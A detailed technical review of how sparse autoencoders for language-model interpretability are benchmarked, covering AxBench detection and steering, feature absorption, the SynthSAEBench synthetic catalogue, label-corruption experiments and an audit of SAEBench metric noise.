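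The SAEs explain little of the variation between models. Wu and colleagues had matching SAEs for the instruction-tuned 9B model, but for the instruction-tuned 2B model they had to use SAEs trained on the base model. Yet the described latents did worse on the 9B model, with an average AUC of 0.645 compared with 0.745. When Wu and colleagues used labels to choose the latent, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.916 and 0.918.

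### Steering and the choice of latent

Better detection did not lead to better steering. AxBench scores a steered answer from 0 to 2 by combining GPT-4o mini's ratings of its fluency, its relevance to the instruction and the presence of the concept. A zero on any of these makes the score zero. Described latents averaged 0.165 and the latents chosen by SAE-A averaged 0.157, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept and 0.615 for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

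*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. The paper found that few latents both detect a concept and make the model produce it. One latent fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary", rather than write about primary things. Another latent pushed the model to write about hair, although the tokens that activated it had no evident connection with hair.

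They therefore devised an output score. To compute it, they amplify a latent on a neutral prompt and measure how likely the model becomes to produce the tokens that the latent's direction favours. They then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B without latents that had low output scores.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
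| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as nearly threefold, but much of it came from rerunning the benchmark, before they excluded anything. The rerun accounts for about 75% of the total rise at layer 31 and about 29% at layer 20. They suggest that the rerun differed because AxBench's exact test instructions were not public, or because the language model that judges the answers is unstable. AxBench scores can nearly triple on a rerun, so the benchmark can't support fine comparisons between methods.

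Excluding latents also excludes their concepts, so the filtered SAE score covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' scores are averages over all 500. The remaining concepts may well be easier, because the output score is higher for latents that promote a consistent set of words.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* also found that steering depends on which latents are chosen. Across 90 SAEs, description scores and AxBench steering scores had a rank correlation of about 0.30. Choosing latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by 52.5% compared with choosing them by output score. Among latents chosen by change in confidence, the correlation disappeared. These results give little reason to expect that more accurate descriptions alone would fix steering.

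### Relabelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

In a partial rebuttal published on 29 May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the written descriptions with Stack Exchange tags, taken from 11 forums on subjects from cooking to law. For each forum, they proceeded as follows:

1. Compare every latent's firing with every tag, using calibrated F1.
2. Discard tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts.
3. Discard latents with an output score below 0.001.
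4. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag.
5. Amplify each latent while the model answers 20 instructions, and use AxBench's ratings to judge whether the tag's topic appears.

They used Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. To limit overfitting, they tuned the procedure only on layer 32 and seven of the forums.

Some of the answers are odd but clearly on topic. When the latent for "alcohol" was amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised drinking responsibly. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results close to AxBench's original ones, so a general difference in their set-up is less likely to have produced the improvement.

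The judge made mistakes here too. Amplifying a latent for "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), but the judge gave the output zero for the concept. In a small trial, students rated some aspects higher than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method.

#### What the improvement can be credited to

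The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the new SAE scores come from tags. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler than most Neuronpedia descriptions. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen think the model may find the simpler labels easier to understand. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but they didn't retrain it on the tags.

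They answer part of this objection by looking at the concept rating alone. Latents scored far below prompting with Neuronpedia's descriptions, but the gap mostly closed with tags. Easier concepts should have helped both methods, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the smaller gap.

Better labels also explain only part of the gain. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected latents their old Neuronpedia descriptions again, these latents still steered better than random ones, even without the filter for output scores. Some of the gain therefore came from picking latents that were easier to steer with or already had better descriptions. With 50 pairs for each of 11 forums, the procedure keeps at most 550 of about 131,000 latents in a layer, or 0.4%. It shows how well the best-matched latents can steer, whereas AxBench sampled from the whole list.

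The choice of autoencoder seems to have mattered least. AxBench used the denser SAEs that Neuronpedia had described. Jørgensen and Hansen mainly used very sparse ones, with about ten latents active per token, but found little difference when they tried both. They say this conflicts with *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, which found its strongest link between interpretability and steering in sparse SAEs. But the two results are compatible, because dense and sparse SAEs could steer equally well on average even if description scores predict steering only in the sparse ones.

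Wu and colleagues chose a steering strength separately for every concept in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen chose one for each latent, so the studies don't differ in this respect either. Jørgensen and Hansen incorrectly state that AxBench used one strength for all latents.

For detection, most of the SAEs' deficit came from how latents were paired with concepts, as the SAE-A results in the original paper had shown. For steering, the evidence doesn't show what percentage of the deficit each cause accounts for, because labels, latents and concepts changed together. The unexplained rise in the rerun by Arad and colleagues is also as large as some of the effects in dispute. Running LoRA and DiffMean on the same tags would settle much of this question.

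#### What the new procedure assumes

The procedure needs a large labelled dataset, so, like a probe, it only works for topics that someone has already named. *Position* (2025) accepts AxBench's results and argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead.

It also assumes that a latent which fires on a topic will make the model write about that topic. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output score made only a modest difference, and were surprised at how often the assumption held. Whether it holds may depend on the model, since they failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) found that choosing only the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy for steering, and suggests adding related latents, since the SAE may have split the concept among them.

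Jørgensen and Hansen go further and propose that successful steering confirms a latent's "ground truth" label. Successful steering does show that the latent affects the model's output, which a correlation with tags could not establish. But the two tests would give different labels to the latent that fires on "primary" and produces "school", and a detection benchmark needs the label for what makes the latent fire. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun AxBench's detection test with their new labels.

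AxBench's original concepts remain in use. *Retrieval is Enough* (July 2026) tests concept detection on ten of them, still defined by the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses all 500 to compare two ways of adapting a model, which reached detection AUCs of 0.571 and 0.686. An inaccurate description does little harm when methods learn from the texts, because it only gives the writer a topic. It does cause errors when the benchmark uses it to judge the latent it came from.

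## Synthetic feature catalogues: how they are built and what they show

A synthetic feature catalogue avoids AxBench's labelling errors because a rule determines every label, whereas AxBench takes its labels from requests that a language model may not follow. Some catalogues use real text and labels that a program can compute, such as whether a word starts with "s". Others contain no text, and the experimenters define the features and generate activations from them.

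### Labels computed from real text

A search pattern is the simplest kind of rule. *Codebook Features* (2023) tested a way of training language models to build their activations from a fixed set of vectors, called codes. One code seemed to fire on years beginning with 2. To check this, the researchers searched for every 2 followed by three more digits, treated the matches as ground truth, and computed the code's precision. They did the same for other codes with simple patterns and compared each code with the neuron that had the highest precision at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than the neurons'.

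A program labels every match for its pattern, but the pattern may differ from the intended definition. The pattern for years, for example, also matches the number in "2500 dollars". Rules for single words can also mislead, because a model may store information about a word on a neighbouring token. One code for fighting could fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" beside it. A rule that marked words about fighting would count this firing as a mistake.

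A detector can also score well against exact labels by using a shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces on their starting squares, because a detector could predict many of these just from how far the game had gone. With these pieces excluded, an SAE trained on activations from the chess model's first layer, which contain very little information about the board, reconstructed the board with an F1 of only 0.01. The linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

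### Feature absorption

First letters are particularly easy to label by rule because people agree that "short" starts with "s". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used them to test hundreds of SAEs, most of them from the Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a few worked examples of spelling followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation at "dog". They then trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

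Latent 6510 in one layer-3 SAE looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but did not fire on "short". The label for "short" is certainly right because it follows from the spelling, whereas an annotator's label might have been wrong. The probe also detects the S in the activation at "short", and the model can spell the word. The model therefore has the information and uses it, so the error must be in the latent.

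Chanin and colleagues then found that another latent, 1085, carries the missing information. It fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction points about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as that of latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

To test whether this contribution mattered, they set each latent to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter changed. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", the effect almost disappeared. They call this feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general feature and the general latent stops firing in those cases.

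Changing the label to "starts with S, except 'short'" would raise latent 6510's score, but it wouldn't help predict which other words the latent misses.

#### Why training produces absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four synthetic features, whose directions were perpendicular to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of samples and each of the other three in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly.

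They then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 was also present, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. Latent 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and latent 1 learned the sum of both directions. The SAE could still reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it needed one latent instead of two when both features were present. If all directions have length 1, the total activation of the latents in such a sample falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. Training favours absorption because it penalises this total.

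Latent 0 now fires in 20% of samples, although feature 0 is present in 25%. The latent's precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. The labels are perfect and the features are linear, so the drop in recall comes entirely from the SAE.

#### Counting cases

A latent can also miss words because several latents systematically divide the letter between them. In one SAE, for example, one latent fires on words with a lowercase "l" and another on words with a capital "L". To avoid counting this as absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on small groups of latents, and added a latent to a letter's group if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

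"A is for Absorption" counts a case of absorption when none of the latents in the group for a word's first letter fire, even though the ordinary probe classifies the word correctly, and a single other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the spelling. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and more often in SAEs that were larger or had fewer latents firing at once. The count is probably too low, because it omits cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to the end of the prompt.

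*SAEBench* (2025) made the test usable in later layers by replacing the step that sets latents to zero with a comparison of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. The result therefore depends more on the probe, whose direction is an estimate even though the labels are exact. The test also no longer checks whether the model's answer depends on the absorbing latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a test of this kind for first letters and extends it to families of concepts.

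Such rules also cover only properties that someone has thought to write a program for. They can show that an SAE handles "starts with S" badly, but not what share of a model's features the SAE captures, because nobody has a full list of those features.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

If experimenters invent every feature, they have the full list. InterpBench plants known mechanisms in a trained transformer. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, instead uses a program to generate activations directly from 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, without a language model.

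Each feature's direction starts as a random vector of length 1. The program then adjusts the directions in 100 small steps to reduce their overlap. Afterwards, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour still averages about 0.15 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

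To decide which features fire in a sample, the program draws a number gᵢ from a standard bell curve for each feature. Feature i fires if

gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is its firing probability and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the bell curve. A feature with a probability of 5% fires when its number is above 1.64. Probabilities range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

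If the numbers were independent, the features would be too. The program therefore builds each one partly from 25 random numbers that all the features share:

gᵢ = Fᵢ₁ε₁ + … + Fᵢ,₂₅ε₂₅ + √δᵢ ηᵢ.

The ε's are the shared numbers, ηᵢ belongs to feature i alone, and δᵢ keeps the variance at 1. Features with similar weights F tend to fire together. In the standard settings, the shared numbers account for about a quarter of the variance of each gᵢ, and two features typically have a weak correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative.

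The program then draws a magnitude for each firing feature from another bell curve. The curve's mean declines from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and the program replaces any negative value with zero.

Most features also belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire in a sample. The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree.

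The activation is a sum of directions weighted by the magnitudes, as in Shi and colleagues' formula, plus a small constant vector b. On average, about 34 features fire in a sample.

#### One sample from start to finish

The features have no names, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose "animal" is a root feature that fires in 10% of samples, and its four children, including "dog" and "bird", should each fire in 2%. A child can fire only when "animal" does, so it needs to fire in 20% of those samples. Competition with its siblings would reduce that rate, so the program first raises the child's probability to 32%. Each child then fires in 1.97% of all samples, close to the intended 2%.

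The program draws 1.60 for "animal", which is above the threshold of 1.28, so "animal" fires. Its four children each have a threshold of 0.47. Only "dog", at 0.90, and "bird", at 0.55, pass. The program picks one of the two at random, in this case "dog", and sets "bird" to zero. In another tree, "Paris" passes its threshold but its parent "city" doesn't, so the program sets "Paris" to zero. "French text", which belongs to no tree, also fires.

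"Animal" gets a magnitude of 5.5, which is 10% above its mean of 5.0. "Dog" draws 4.6, and the program raises this by the same 10%, to 5.06, because a child's strength scales with its parent's. "French text" gets 4.2. If d stands for a feature's direction, the activation is

a = 5.5 d(animal) + 5.06 d(dog) + 4.2 d(French text) + about 31 other features + b.

The labels record "animal", "dog" and "French text" as present and "bird" and "Paris" as absent. The SAE receives only the 768 numbers in a.

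Superposition still makes these features difficult to detect. The activations have an average length of 28, so overlaps with other firing features typically shift a reading along the "bird" direction by about ±1 (28/√768). A feature that is present adds 4 or 5. Most absent features are therefore easy to rule out, but with thousands of rare features, some absent ones will have high readings by chance.

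The program produces about 300,000 labelled samples per second. Training one SAE on 200 million of them takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor.

### Two ways to score recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure separately whether an SAE has learned the right directions and whether its latents fire at the right times.

The score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. A matching algorithm pairs latents with features, using each at most once, so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. MCC is the average over these pairs:

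MCC = (1/M) Σ |w(latent) · d(feature)|,

where M is the number of pairs and w and d are directions of length 1. If every latent matches a different feature exactly, MCC is 1.

To compute F1, the benchmark matches each latent with the feature whose direction is closest to its own, even if another latent has the same match. It then calculates the latent's F1 against that feature's labels and averages the scores over all latents. It also reports uniqueness, the number of different features matched this way divided by the number of latents.

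In the absorption example, latent 1's F1 depends heavily on which feature the program matches it with. Latent 1 learned the sum of the two features' directions, so it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. It fires exactly when feature 1 is present, so its F1 is 1 if the program matches it with feature 1. If a tiny difference in direction makes feature 0 the closer match, its recall falls to 0.2 and its F1 to 0.33, although it fires on the same samples. MCC hardly changes, because latent 0 is already the better match for feature 0.

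This could easily happen in SynthSAEBench. A parent is more common than its child, so its average magnitude is slightly larger. A child's latent that had completely absorbed the parent would therefore point slightly more towards the parent than the child. Matching by firing instead of direction would give this latent a much higher F1.

Averaging over latents also leaves out features that no latent matches. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that real models probably have far more features than any SAE has latents. Such an SAE can match at most a quarter of the catalogue's 16,384 features. If its latents averaged an F1 of 0.88 and each matched a different feature, the average over all features would be 0.22, counting unmatched features as zero. They note that the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 that fire in an average sample, so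 the features an SAE leaves out are mostly rare.

### Results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0, the average number of latents that fire per sample, from 15 to 45 and trained five types of SAE five times each at every setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, and the best MCC. These SAEs learn nested dictionaries, in which the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 512 and the first 2,048. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features.

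The labels here are exact, so annotator error can't explain an F1 of 0.88. On a benchmark with a human or model annotator, a perfect detector would get that score if the annotator missed 21% of the positives. The features are also known to exist and to be linear, so the low score can't be due to the model representing something else.

The probes reached an F1 of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968), so the activations contain enough information for nearly perfect detection. The comparison with the latents isn't quite even, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the best of 499 thresholds for each probe but counted a latent as firing at any activation above zero. They also tested the probes on the 4,096 most common features and each latent on whichever feature it matched. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in thresholds or in the features tested.

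Raising L0, the average number of latents an SAE uses per sample, increased recall and lowered precision. With a higher L0, each latent fires on weaker evidence, so it catches more true cases but also more accidental overlaps. Chanin and colleagues had found the same trade-off for first letters in Gemma 2 2B, where SAEs with a low L0 tended to have precise latents that missed many words.

#### Good reconstruction without the right features

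Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 and MCC. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, whereas most SAEs compute all their latents in one step.

To find out why Matching Pursuit SAEs recovered features so poorly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same 16,384 features into spaces of between 256 and 1,536 dimensions. Features overlap more in smaller spaces, which made reconstruction worse for every other type of SAE tested. Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved, even though its F1 and MCC fell. It probably improved because Matching Pursuit picks features one at a time and can use accidental overlaps to fit the part of the input not yet reconstructed, even when the features it picks are absent.

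This result would be hard to obtain from a language model, because researchers can't vary the overlap of its features while holding the rest constant. It is also a reason not to choose an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations.

#### Closing the gap with probes

SAEs later closed the gap with probes. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, a post from March 2026, Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to propose and test changes to the SAE. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, which matched the probes. A commenter reported reaching 0.989 by checking each firing latent and switching it off if the reconstruction didn't need it. That method changes when latents fire but leaves their directions alone, which suggests that poor firing decisions were an important part of the original gap.

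MCC rose much less, from 0.78 to 0.84. To investigate the limit, Chanin gave an SAE's decoder the true feature activations and trained only the directions. MCC reached about 0.87 with 4,096 latents. When a dictionary is too small, tilting its directions towards features that have no latent of their own can apparently reduce reconstruction error. A latent can therefore fire at almost exactly the right times and still point in a slightly wrong direction.

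### Objections to generated catalogues

Every feature in the SynthSAEBench catalogue is a single direction, but some models represent days and months as circles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for linear features, so an SAE that fails when all the features are linear is unlikely to work on a real model. They add that nonlinear features, which people often blame for SAEs' failures, can't be the only cause, because SAEs also fail on SynthSAEBench.

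The reply rebuts that excuse, but as a general rule for rejecting methods it holds only if the catalogue is no harder than a real model in any respect that matters, and nobody knows whether it is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features or the right amount of overlap, correlation and hierarchy. The random directions may also make the task harder. A trained model could place features that often occur together further apart, reducing interference, while the program ignores co-occurrence when it assigns directions.

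The ranking of SAE types was fairly stable in tests that changed one setting at a time, though it did not hold under every setting. Stronger correlations lowered F1 slightly, and changing the number of shared random numbers made almost no difference. Matryoshka SAEs still did best when the hierarchy was deepened to six levels below each root. When magnitudes varied much more widely, F1 fell for every type of SAE because weak firings became hard to distinguish from overlap. MCC rose, however, and was highest for standard SAEs with a simple penalty on total activation.

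#### A catalogue with different settings

Larger changes can produce very different results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of features with no hierarchy or correlation and gave their SAEs exactly one latent per feature.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
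| Features firing per sample | About 34 | 20 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Typical overlap noise, relative to a feature's magnitude | About 0.2 | About 0.45 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the other settings. It suggests the smaller catalogue is about twice as noisy, even though it looks simpler.

A feature counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents only on average over a batch of samples, recovered three features out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. These failures did not show up in reconstruction quality, since the SAEs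 accounted for about 70% of the variance in both cases.

Matryoshka SAEs were the best type on one catalogue and close to useless on the other. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all features and so counted every rare feature that an SAE missed. But differences in scoring can't explain the contrast between TopK and BatchTopK, which appeared within a single catalogue under the same score. If failure on a generated catalogue were enough to reject a method, its rejection would depend on which catalogue a researcher chose.

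#### Features without names

SynthSAEBench also can't test descriptions, because its features don't correspond to any text, and detection, fuzzing and AxBench's tests all need text. Generated activations can show whether an SAE finds a feature and when its latents fire, but checking whether "starts with S" is a good description of a latent still requires real text, with labels computed by rule where possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't claim otherwise, and present SynthSAEBench as a tool for developing and debugging SAEs that doesn't replace benchmarks on language models.

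### Do the results carry over to real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that they do, because SynthSAEBench reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests.
- SAEs detect known features less well than probes.
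- Raising L0 trades precision for recall.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

The patterns show that the catalogue captures some of what makes language models difficult for SAEs. They are weaker evidence that the catalogue can predict anything new, because the researchers knew about the patterns beforehand and deliberately included properties known to cause trouble. Hierarchy, for example, was already known to cause absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs reserve part of their dictionary for general features. Some of the patterns may also appear in almost any catalogue with overlapping features. The trade-off between precision and recall, for instance, probably doesn't depend on having 128 trees.

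Methods developed after the benchmark's release are a harder test of it. One of Claude's main improvements was an encoder that refines, over several steps, its estimate of which latents should fire. It raised F1 by a few percentage points on SynthSAEBench, but *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* reports that the encoder with the same settings "seems to break" on language models. A gentler version produced differences too small to separate from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to this one catalogue, a likely result when an agent tries many changes and keeps those that raise the score.

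BeFOND, another method that refines its estimate in steps, gives a more favourable result. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes how its latents compete to explain the activation. When one latent accounts for part of the activation, others with overlapping directions become less active. BeFOND also adjusts learning so that it doesn't learn rare features much more slowly than common ones. With 16,384 latents, one for each feature in SynthSAEBench, it had the best MCC and F1 of the methods tested, including on the rarest quarter of the features.

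The same method, BeFOND, did well on Gemma 2 2B. With about 524,000 latents, it scored 0.827 on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute in a model without disturbing others. BatchTopK scored 0.748. When a classifier could use only one latent, its accuracy was 0.789 with BeFOND and 0.774 with Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin is one of the paper's authors, so this isn't an independent test of the benchmark, but nobody had generated the data for this purpose.

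The order of the older methods carried over less well from SynthSAEBench to RAVEL. Matryoshka SAEs lead on SynthSAEBench, but at that size BatchTopK had the best RAVEL score among the ordinary SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained. This doesn't refute the benchmark, because the two tests measure different things, but it does mean that a ranking on generated features can't replace a ranking on every practical task.

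The scores on real models are also an uncertain standard. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping either their directions or their firing patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. BeFOND's lead of 0.08 on RAVEL is much larger than these differences, but its lead of 0.015 on single-latent detection is not. Because SAEs with random components nearly match normal ones on these tests, agreement between the tests and a generated catalogue is weak evidence that either measures the recovery of real features.

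Chanin estimates that properly testing one change to an SAE on a language model can easily cost more than $1,000, because the results vary so much between runs. He plans to build a set of synthetic catalogues with different properties, so that a method has to do well on all of them before anyone pays to test it on a real model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether other benchmarks' scores track known quality.

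## Separating the method's errors from the labeller's

Researchers can also use exact labels, such as SynthSAEBench's, to measure how much an annotator's mistakes would have changed a score. They can add mistakes to the labels at known rates and score the same detectors again.

### Score, corrupt, score again

The experiment has three steps:

1. Score each method against the exact labels.
2. Corrupt the labels by marking a share α of the true negatives as positive and a share β of the true positives as negative.
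3. Score the same firings against the corrupted labels.

The first score depends only on the method. Since the firings stay the same, any change in the score comes from the labels.

Suppose a feature is present in 1% of samples, and that α = 1% and β = 10%. The formula for measured F1 gives these scores for SynthSAEBench's probes, for an SAE whose precision and recall are both 0.88, and for a perfect detector.

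| Detector | F1, exact labels | F1, corrupted labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.38 |
| Probe | 0.974 | 0.61 | −0.37 |
| SAE | 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.33 |

A researcher with only the corrupted labels might attribute the whole shortfall between 0.55 and 1 to the SAE. The exact labels make it possible to separate the two sources of error: the SAE's own errors account for 0.12 of the shortfall and the label errors for 0.33. The gap between the probe and the SAE also shrinks from 0.09 to 0.06.

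These shares depend on where the comparison starts. The same labels lower a perfect detector's score by 0.38, which leaves only 0.07 to attribute to the SAE's errors. Reporting both scores is therefore safer than stating what percentage of a low score is due to annotator error.

Corrupted labels can also make two equally good SAEs score differently. An SAE with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.80 has an F1 of 0.88, and so does one with these values swapped. On the corrupted labels, the more precise SAE scores 0.53 and the other scores 0.57. Raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision, so labels with many false positives can make a high L0 look better than it is.

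A small test needs more than one round of corruption. With 10,000 samples, the probe's score on corrupted labels has a standard deviation of about 0.025 depending on which labels happen to flip, which is nearly half the remaining gap. Scoring both methods on the same corrupted labels removes most of this variation from the gap, and repeating the corruption reduces it further.

Researchers also have to choose which labels to corrupt. Corrupting the test labels, as in this example, measures how much a benchmark's scores depend on its annotator. To measure how well a method works when its training labels are wrong, researchers can corrupt those labels instead and test on correct ones.

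### Oracles, random SAEs and simple baselines

Exact labels can't reveal a fault in the scoring procedure itself. To check for one, researchers can score detectors whose quality they already know.

An oracle is a detector that is correct by construction. In a synthetic catalogue, the experimenter can build one by giving an SAE the true feature directions and making each latent fire exactly when its feature is present. If a trained SAE scores higher than the oracle on exact labels, something is wrong with the score.

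SAEs that should fail, such as one with random weights or one whose directions have been shuffled among its latents, provide a floor for the scores. If a random SAE gets an accuracy of 0.74, a trained SAE's 0.86 is much less impressive than it would seem compared with a chance accuracy of 0.5.

A simple baseline can be just as informative. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared trained SAE latents with the raw coordinates of the SAE inputs. For each label, the researchers used 600 texts to choose the best latent and the best coordinate, then measured the AUC of both on 1,200 others. The coordinates had the higher average AUC in all 18 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.18. The comparisons covered nine model-task pairs at two sparsity levels, so they aren't 18 independent results.

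### The audit of SAEBench

In May 2026, David Chanin published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which tests six of SAEBench's metrics against the SynthSAEBench catalogue. Chanin is a co-author of both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

- Sparse probing picks the few latents that best separate, say, French texts from others, and trains a probe on those latents alone. It uses five datasets.
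- The sae-probes metric does the same with 113 datasets and tunes each probe more carefully.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for profession whose training data are biased, so that every doctor is a man, for example. It deletes the N latents that respond most to gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) has a probe for each of several professions. It deletes the N latents that matter most to one probe, then subtracts the average damage to the other probes from the damage to that one.
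- The description test is a version of detection, in which a judge predicts a latent's firing from its description.
- RAVEL tests edits to a single attribute, such as a city's country.

#### Score changes from reseeding

Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise in the metric.

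| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Description test | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when someone runs a metric once on each of two SAEs. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, where s is the metric's own. Because s comes from only five runs, 95% confidence requires a difference of 2.78 times that, or about 3.93s. For TPP, this is larger than the score itself. Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the multiplier to about 2.3. (The paper gives 1.6, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

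RAVEL's combined score averages two parts, one for changing the intended attribute and one for preserving the others. Each part had a standard deviation of about 0.02, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001, so a gain in one part must have come with an almost equal loss in the other.

Reseed noise is different from annotator noise. A new seed changes the random choices in an evaluation, such as which latents the judge sees, but doesn't correct wrong labels in the dataset. A perfect French detector scored against the annotator in the earlier example would get 0.62 on the same text in every run, so its reseed noise would be zero even though its score would be far too low.

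The audit doesn't measure annotator noise. It comes closest in a version of the description test that uses the same 1,000 latents in every run, so most of the remaining variation comes from the language models. The standard deviation across runs was 0.002, which reflects how consistent the models are, not how accurate.

#### Scores during training

Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly while training them on Gemma 2 2B. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of N = 10.

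He then compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of the 34 scores differed between the designs by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. For several others, including SCR at its standard setting, a different design scored best from each of the three starting points. A researcher who trained each design only once could easily have picked a winner by luck.

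#### Thirty-five SAEs with known quality

A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five types at seven L0 levels each, and computed their true MCC and F1. He then rebuilt three of the metrics, using synthetic features in place of professions and languages. He couldn't include the description test, which requires text, or RAVEL, which requires a language model.

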